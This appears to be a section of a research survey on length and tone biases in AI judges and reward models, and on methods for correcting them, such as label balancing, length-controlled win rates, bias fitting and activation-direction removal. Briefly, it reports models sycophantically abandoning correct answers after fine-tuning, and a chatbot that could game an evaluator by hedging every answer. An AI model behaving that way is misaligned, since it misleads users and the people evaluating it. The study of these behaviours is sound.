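In *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026) followed two families of 7-billion-parameter models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and had each version judge 200 pairs of short stories. Training made the models' own stories clearly more predictable but barely changed how much they favored predictable stories as judges. This is good evidence that a change in how a model writes need not carry over to how it judges.

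Length preferences did change. The researchers estimated how a story's length affected its chance of winning, with its predictability held constant. When they asked which story was better, the effect of doubling its length was:

| | Base model | After all training |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 | 5 points less likely to win | 11 points less likely to win |
| Zephyr | 5 points more likely to win | 12 points more likely to win |

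In both families, training more than doubled a preference the base model already had, although the two preferences were opposite. This fits Li and colleagues' finding that alignment strengthens a model's verdicts without changing their direction. Some of the growth may come only from the judges becoming more decisive, because the spread of their probabilities roughly doubled on the same pairs, at least when they were asked which story was more creative.

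When asked which story was "more creative", both families came to favor longer stories more as training progressed, so the fully trained OLMo-2 preferred longer stories as "more creative" but shorter ones as "better". The "creative" results deserve less trust because, on that question, none of the trained judges reliably preferred a story to a scrambled copy of itself, and one chose the scrambled copy 87% of the time.

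The study used only ten writing prompts and gives no margins of error for the length effects. The researchers also cut off stories at 220 tokens, so some of the longest ended mid-sentence, and a judge could reasonably mark those down. They didn't compare human labels with AI labels, so even if the change is real, it might not come from human feedback.

Research on other biases shows that they arise at different stages of training. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that base models already favor their own answers when they judge, and that post-training doesn't make this worse. By contrast, *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026) found that base models almost never follow misleading cues, such as a wrong answer suggested by the user. In one model series, the share of cases in which the model abandoned an answer it knew rose from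 5.3% to 57.7% after supervised fine-tuning. That stage comes before a model trains on preference labels, so a bias can appear during post-training without coming from raters' choices.

Base and aligned judges are also hard to compare, since a base model hasn't learned to follow instructions and may show little bias only because it judges badly. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared two base models with their instruction-trained versions but declined to attribute the differences to the content of post-training. Part of each difference came from turning the model into a competent judge, and the comparison couldn't separate that from what the model had learned about people's preferences.

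### What happens when the labels change

Changing the labels avoids this problem, because researchers can start from the same model each time. Singhal and colleagues removed the lean toward length by discarding pairs until longer and shorter answers won equally often at each size of length difference. They then trained the reward models again:

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with length, original labels | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
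| Correlation with length, balanced labels | −0.13 | −0.09 | 0.62 |
| Accuracy, original labels | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy, balanced labels | 52.6% | 61.9% | 73.1% |

Stack provides the best evidence for inheritance. The link with length disappeared, but the reward model still predicted votes much better than chance. A chatbot trained with it wrote answers averaging 148 tokens, down from 203 before training, and beat one trained with the original reward model in 57% of comparisons. Stack's labels come from people, though from upvotes rather than direct comparisons.

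WebGPT is the only one of the three with labels from human raters, and its result is harder to interpret. The correlation vanished, but the model also lost most of its ability to predict the labels. It may have stopped favoring length because it learned very little overall. Balancing also leaves fewer pairs to train on, and a control that discarded the same number at random would show how much that matters.

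In RLCD, balancing hardly reduced the correlation, so a reward model can score longer answers higher even when its labels don't favor them. The bias might come from the base model, or from some other feature of the preferred answers that correlates with length.

Bharadwaj and colleagues added preference pairs instead of removing them. They trained their reward models further on 1,000 examples in which a padded answer always lost, and the models' skew toward length fell by about 15 points (95% interval roughly 1 to 30). This shows that labels can reduce the bias but not that they caused it, because new training can weaken a preference whatever its source. Christian and colleagues found that the value biases their reward models took from pretraining also faded with more preference data.

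Those pretraining biases can also persist through preference training. Christian and colleagues found a large gap between Llama and Gemma reward models even after training on more than 630,000 preferences. These models were GRMs, a type of reward model whose training deliberately preserves more of the original language model. Two of Bharadwaj and colleagues' four reward models were also GRMs, which is another reason to suspect that some of their preference for padding predates the Skywork labels.

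A judge can also inherit a bias from AI labels, with no human raters involved. *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports on judges trained on the verdicts and written feedback of a "teacher" model, either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. These judges ranked their own teacher's answers too high. To separate the effects of the verdicts and the feedback, the researchers also trained judges only on cases where both teachers had given the same verdict. They concluded that the verdicts and the feedback each contributed to the bias. A teacher that favors padding could pass on a length bias in the same way.

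*RewardBench 2* (2025) found separate effects of the base model and the preference data. Reward models slightly favored answers from the language model they were built on, whichever preference data they were trained on. Reward models trained on preference data from Tulu, an open family of models, also favored Tulu's answers more than those trained on Skywork data did. A length bias could likewise come partly from each source.

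*Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested whether cognitive biases, errors of reasoning like those psychologists find in people, come from pretraining or fine-tuning. The researchers fine-tuned different pretrained models on each other's instruction data. They could then see whether each model kept its own pattern of biases, which would make pretraining the likely source, or developed biases similar to those of other models trained on the same instructions. They concluded that the biases come mainly from pretraining and that fine-tuning modifies them.

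An experiment on length would train two base models separately on three sets of human labels: the original set, a subset balanced for length, and a random subset of the same size. The researchers would then test all six evaluators on padded pairs that people had also judged. An experiment on tone would instead balance how often hedged answers win. Zhou and colleagues suggested swapping some labels to counter the bias against uncertainty, but they didn't try it and warned that it could introduce new biases.

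## How to reduce the biases, and toward what target

Developers can reduce length and tone biases by collecting better human labels, changing a judge's prompt, adjusting a leaderboard statistically, or retraining or editing a reward model. Retraining and editing have had the clearest effects, while an instruction to ignore length barely changed judges' verdicts. Several of these methods can overcorrect, so developers first have to decide how an unbiased evaluator would behave.

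### Three possible targets

One target is for the evaluator to choose long or hedged answers about as often as human raters do, which is the standard Bharadwaj and colleagues use. Another is for it to prefer answers that have been checked as correct over wrong ones, however they are worded, as in the ideal order Fein and colleagues propose. The third is to remove the influence of length or tone altogether, which most statistical corrections attempt.

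The targets can imply different judgments of the same answer. Suppose that most raters can't check the correct but hedged answer "I'm not sure, but I think they keep for up to one week", and that they prefer answers without hedges.

| Target | Hedged answer against "They keep for up to one week" | Hedged answer against "They keep for up to three weeks" |
|---|---|---|
| Match the raters | Loses | Loses |
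| Match a checked answer | Loses narrowly or ties | Wins |
| Remove the influence of hedging | Ties | Wins only if the evaluator can tell that one week is right |

Matching the raters' choices makes sense for predicting what users will like, but in this case it means preferring unsafe advice. Matching checked answers avoids that, but it only works for questions with known answers, such as arithmetic, and not for tasks like writing cover letters. Removing the influence of hedging doesn't require known answers, but it values a useful warning no more than an empty one. Developers should use checked answers where they have them and the choices of careful raters for the rest.

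### Better human labels

An evaluator that matches its raters repeats their mistakes, so matching raters is a good target only if their labels are accurate. Giving raters reference answers is the best-supported way to improve the labels. EMBER's raters had reference answers and were equally accurate on plain and hedged answers, while Hosking and colleagues' raters had none and overlooked many more errors in assertive answers. This evidence is indirect, because the two studies used different tasks. Reference answers take expert time to write, but each one can be used to check every answer to the same question.

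A separate factuality score is not enough. Hosking and colleagues had a separate group of crowdworkers mark errors, who still missed most of the factual errors in assertive answers. More time to check might have helped, but the experiment did not test this.

Trained raters with access to sources can still favor longer answers. Hou and colleagues studied two datasets, ResearchQA and SciArena, in which annotators could open the cited sources. The PhD-level annotators in ResearchQA seem to have looked at the references. When an answer had one standard deviation more mismatches between its citations and its reference list, its chance of winning with human raters fell by about 10 percentage points. AI judges showed no comparable penalty. Yet the ResearchQA annotators also strongly preferred longer answers, while the researchers who voted in SciArena had no clear preference about length. Hou and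 colleagues recommend clear rubrics and tools that show raters the relevant passage of a source, but they did not test whether either reduces length bias.

### Prompts for AI judges

The simplest correction is to tell the judge to ignore length. Hou and colleagues added the sentence "Do NOT allow the length of the responses to influence your evaluation" to their prompt and ran all four judges on SciArena again. Between 97% and 99% of the verdicts stayed the same, so the longer answer's share of wins can have fallen by at most about 3 points. Hou and colleagues don't report the effect of length under the new prompt, but three of the judges had clearly favored longer answers before, and the instruction can't have removed much of that preference. EMBER's warning about tone had similarly little effect.

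More elaborate procedures did not reliably help either. *Judging the Judges* compared nine strategies, including the minimal prompt, asking twice with the answers in opposite orders, taking a majority vote over three runs, using a scoring rubric, and asking for step-by-step analysis. None of the strategies the study describes told the judge to ignore length, and none reduced the preference for padding in all five judges.

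The strategy that combined analysis, a rubric and both answer orders increased that preference in four of the five. But it also produced the largest gains in agreement with human labels on MT-Bench, including 7.5 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 4.5 for Llama 3.3 70B.

A strategy can help with one bias or task and hurt with another. Step-by-step analysis weakened Claude's preference for markdown formatting from 0.68 to 0.49, on a scale where zero means no preference, but moved its score for padding from slightly negative to slightly positive. It also raised Claude's accuracy from 74% to 87% on LLMBar, a benchmark in which the worse answer is superficially appealing. Judging each pair of answers in both orders lowered accuracy on LLMBar for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. This strategy records a tie when the two verdicts conflict, which is a mistake when one answer is clearly better.

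A developer who needs a judge with little length bias should try other judges before trying more prompts, since some judges, such as Skywork-Critic, showed little or no such bias to begin with.

### Correcting a leaderboard

A leaderboard can keep a biased judge and adjust the results afterward. AlpacaEval is a benchmark in which GPT-4 compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model, which gave wordy models an advantage. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) introduced a corrected score, the length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often a model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In simplified form, the regression behind it is:

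P(model beats baseline) = σ(θ + γΔ)

Here θ is the model's advantage over the baseline apart from length, Δ is the standardized difference in length, and γ is the effect of length on the judge. After fitting the regression, the leaderboard sets Δ to zero and recalculates the win rate. Suppose θ is 0.1, γ is 0.3, and the model's answers are always one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The raw win rate is σ(0.4), or 60%, and the length-controlled rate is σ(0.1), or 52%.

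In 2024, this correction raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena from 0.94 to 0.98. The closer match suggests that GPT-4 had favored length more than Arena voters did. Because those voters also favor longer answers, the corrected ranking may still have a length bias.

The correction is less reliable for a model that always writes long answers, because it has to estimate how the model would do at the baseline's length from long answers alone. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the estimate needs some short and some long answers from every model, and that AlpacaEval doesn't check for them. It suggests prompting a model for shorter or longer answers when one kind is missing.

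Developers can still raise a length-controlled score by adjusting length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) trained a version of Llama 3 8B to follow length limits. Changing only the limit moved the model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29%. Some of that variation may reflect real quality, because a very tight limit can force a model to leave out something useful. The paper instead proposes stating a length limit in each question, which gives the model and the judge the same target length.

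Setting the length term to zero also removes any credit that longer answers deserve for being more complete. Arena acknowledges that its own style adjustment has this problem.

### Retraining a reward model

Bharadwaj and colleagues trained reward models further on counterfactual examples. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature they wanted to correct for, and used GPT-4o to add that feature to the rejected answer, for example by padding the text. The chosen answer was still labeled as preferred. They mixed these pairs with ordinary ones from Chatbot Arena. After the training, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and overall accuracy on RewardBench hardly changed.

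The average hides large differences between the five features:

| Feature | Change in miscalibration |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 points |
| Jargon | −17.1 points |
| Length | −3.4 points |
| Flattery | +3.8 points (40.6% to 44.4%) |
| Lists | +4.7 points (12.6% to 17.3%) |

Before the extra training, the models chose lists about as often as people did and flattering answers less often, so there was no excess to remove. The training pairs also didn't match the researchers' goal, which was for the models to choose answers with each feature as often as people do. In every new pair, the answer with the feature loses.

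The small improvement for length fits this problem. The reward models' skew toward padding fell by about 15 points, but their miscalibration fell by only 3.4. People preferred the shorter version in two-thirds of these pairs. If the models had switched their verdicts to the shorter version in 15% of pairs, regardless of people's choices, about 10% of verdicts would have become right and 5% wrong, a net gain of about 5 points. The actual improvement was smaller, so the training seems to have taught the models to penalize length in general rather than to identify the long answers people dislike.

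**Fitted length correction.** Another approach is to estimate how a reward model's scores depend on length, then train that dependence away. In an early version, *Loose lips sink ships* (Shen, Zheng and colleagues, 2023) trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model together with a much smaller one. Random noise added to the smaller model's input disrupted the meaning, so that the model would learn mainly length. The researchers discarded the smaller model after training.

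Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, gave the small model nothing but the length of the answer. Their procedure has three steps:

1. They train an ordinary reward model, length bias included.
2. They train the small model to predict the reward model's scores from length alone.
3. They train the reward model again with an added penalty, and let the two models take turns so that the small one can keep up with the changes.

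The loss in the third step is:

loss = preference loss + |ρ(r, r̂)|

The preference loss is the usual Bradley–Terry penalty, r is the reward model's score, r̂ is the small model's prediction, and ρ is the correlation between r and r̂. The reward model is trained to predict people's choices while keeping its scores unpredictable from length. The fitted curve rose steeply up to about 100 tokens and then flattened, so a fixed penalty per token would be too weak for short answers or too harsh for long ones.

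Zhao and colleagues compared their method with two simpler ones on HH-RLHF, the dataset of human choices that Saito and colleagues used. One subtracts a fixed amount per token. The other, ODIN, gives the reward model separate outputs for length and quality. People chose the longer answer in 58% of the test pairs. The last column uses this figure and the accuracies to estimate how often each model chose the longer answer, ignoring pairs of equal length.

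| Reward model (Qwen2.5 7B) | Accuracy where people chose the longer answer | Accuracy where people chose the shorter one | Choice of longer answers, compared with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 80.7% | 56.9% | +6.9 points |
| Fixed penalty per token | 79.8% | 59.0% | +5.5 points |
| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | +4.6 points |
| Fitted correction | 73.6% | 65.7% | −0.9 points |

Overall accuracy barely changed, from 70.1% to 69.8%. The method aims to remove the influence of length, but on these pairs it also came close to the other target, matching the raters. With Gemma 2 9B, however, the same correction took the figure from +10.9 points to −3.8, so the corrected model chose longer answers less often than people did.

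Chatbots trained on each reward model's choices provide the best evidence that the correction did not harm quality. With the fitted correction, the Qwen chatbot's average answer fell from 254 tokens to 174, while its raw win rate against the starting model rose from 61.7% to 67.3%. GPT-4 judged the answers and tends to favor longer ones, so the shorter answers probably won for reasons other than length.

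**Confidence calibration.** Leng and colleagues addressed reward models' preference for high confidence numbers. They trained the reward model on copies of the same answer with different numbers attached:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen, high) − r(chosen, low)) − log σ(r(rejected, low) − r(rejected, high))

The loss is smallest when the model prefers high confidence on chosen answers and low confidence on rejected ones.

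Their alternative leaves the reward model alone and adjusts each reward while the chatbot is training:

reward = r̂ + 2(r̂ − m)(s − 0.5)

Here r̂ is the score of the answer without its confidence number, m is a running average of recent scores, and s is the stated confidence on a scale from 0 to 1. Suppose m is 0.5. An answer that scores 1.0 gets a reward of 1.4 if the chatbot states 90% confidence and 0.6 if it states 10%. An answer that scores 0 gets −0.4 at 90% confidence and 0.4 at 10%. Stating high confidence therefore raises the reward only when the answer scores above m.

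The researchers measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, Llama 3 8B had an error of 17.3 points after standard training, 12.1 with the retrained reward model and 4.6 with the adjusted reward. Accuracy stayed at about 77%. On grade-school math answered without written steps, where the chatbot was right only about 11% of the time, the two methods reduced the error only from 88 points to 84 and 80, respectively. They slightly lowered the chatbot's score on Arena-Hard, a test of general ability on difficult requests, from 14.6 to 14.1 and 13.7.

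A chatbot's calibration error can fall without its stated confidence getting better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On CommonsenseQA, the score for this separation was 0.58 both before and after the reward adjustment, where 0.5 is chance. Calibration error fell there because the chatbot stated less confidence overall. On the other datasets, the separation score rose in some cases and fell in others.

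Both methods also rely on preference labels or reward scores to decide which answers deserve confidence. If raters chose a wrong answer, the training rewards high confidence in it. Because the experiments used numerical confidence scores, they don't show whether the same training would fix the penalty for phrases such as "I'm not sure, but".

### Removing a direction from the model's internal state

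Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. A reward model turns an answer into a long list of numbers, its internal state, and calculates the score from that. To correct for hedging, the researchers:

1. Wrote pairs of answers that differed only in whether they began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".
2. Subtracted the average internal state for the plain answers from the average for the hedged ones, which gave a direction associated with hedging.
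3. Removed the part of each answer's state that lay along that direction before the model calculated the score.

The last step is:

h′ = h − α(p · h)p

Here h is the internal state, p is the direction, scaled to length 1, and α is the strength of the correction. If h had only two numbers, (3, 4), and p were (1, 0), the correction would give (0, 4) when α is 1.

After this correction, all five reward models came closer to the ideal order. A model tended to score the plain version higher when it could identify the correct answer, and the hedged version higher when it couldn't. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2, a general test, stayed at 70.1%.

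The right strength depends on the model. In a separate test, the researchers removed directions associated with the labels "low", "medium" and "high" confidence, then measured how well each model's preferred label tracked whether it could answer the question:

| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Qwen 8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| AllenAI Llama 8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
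| Skywork Llama 8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |

At a strength of 1, the correlation doubled for one Skywork model and fell by nearly two-thirds for the other. At 1.5, it was close to zero for all three models. The direction evidently contained useful information about confidence as well as the bias.

To find the direction for length, the researchers used correct solutions to math problems, in concise versions of about 171 words and verbose versions of about 477. Removing this direction lowered average RewardBench 2 accuracy from 70.1% to 69.3%. Their test ruled out a loss of 5 points or more, but a smaller loss could still matter because the top five models on that leaderboard differ by only about 5 points. When the corrected models chose from 64 solutions to new math problems, accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%.

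The correction may not carry over to every kind of question. For open-ended requests from AlpacaEval, the researchers calculated a new length direction from 293 other prompts instead of reusing the one from math. The new direction improved the length-controlled win rate for four of the five models. The method could not reduce agreement with users' wrong opinions without also reducing agreement with their right ones or causing other problems.

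### When a correction goes too far

Several newer reward models that Fein and colleagues studied already penalized length. They were more likely to pick a wrong solution over the correct one when the correct one was verbose. Their developers had curated the training data to prevent a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues suggest that this curation caused the opposite bias.

The usual measure of length bias, the correlation between score and length, can miss a penalty on long solutions. Skywork Llama 8B's scores had a correlation of 0.27 with length across the varied answers in RewardBench 2, but this may not reflect a preference for length, because longer answers there may also be better. In the math test, the extra words added nothing. Forcing the correlation to zero would probably have made the model penalize long solutions more. Removing the length direction raised the correlation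 slightly, to 0.31.

Removing all influence of length also removes credit for completeness. Suppose each useful fact adds 10 words and deserves 1 point, and nothing else affects length or quality. Scores then rise by 0.1 point per word. A correction that removes this trend subtracts 0.1 point per word, so an extra fact gains 1 point and loses 1 point. The condition about refrigerating eggs within two hours would add nothing to the score. In real data, some long answers are padded and some short ones are complete, so part of the credit survives. In Hu and colleagues' terms, the correction keeps desirability but discards information mass along with the padding. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty, since people often have good reason to prefer a detailed answer.

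Corrections for tone can fail in a similar way. If an evaluator rewards every hedge, a chatbot can raise its score by starting every answer with "I'm not sure, but". If 40% of its answers are wrong, readers still can't tell which ones, because every answer has the same warning. A hedge is useful only if it appears more often on wrong answers than on right ones, so an evaluator should reward hedges only on wrong answers.

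### A checklist for accepting a corrected evaluator

1. Write down the target before making the correction, and judge the result by that target.
2. For length, test padded answers, cut answers, and pairs in which the shorter answer contains more. The corrected evaluator should stop favoring padding but still choose the more complete answer.
3. For tone, test right and wrong answers separately. A hedge should help a wrong answer, and it should not make a correct answer lose to a wrong one.
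4. Have people judge the same pairs, and report both skew and miscalibration. If skew improves much more than miscalibration, the evaluator may have learned a blanket dislike of the feature.
5. Check features that the correction did not target, such as lists and flattery.
6. Measure overall accuracy on new kinds of questions, and decide in advance how large a loss is acceptable.
7. If the evaluator will train a chatbot, run a short training first. Check whether the chatbot's answers become too brief, and whether it hedges more on the answers it gets wrong or on all of them.
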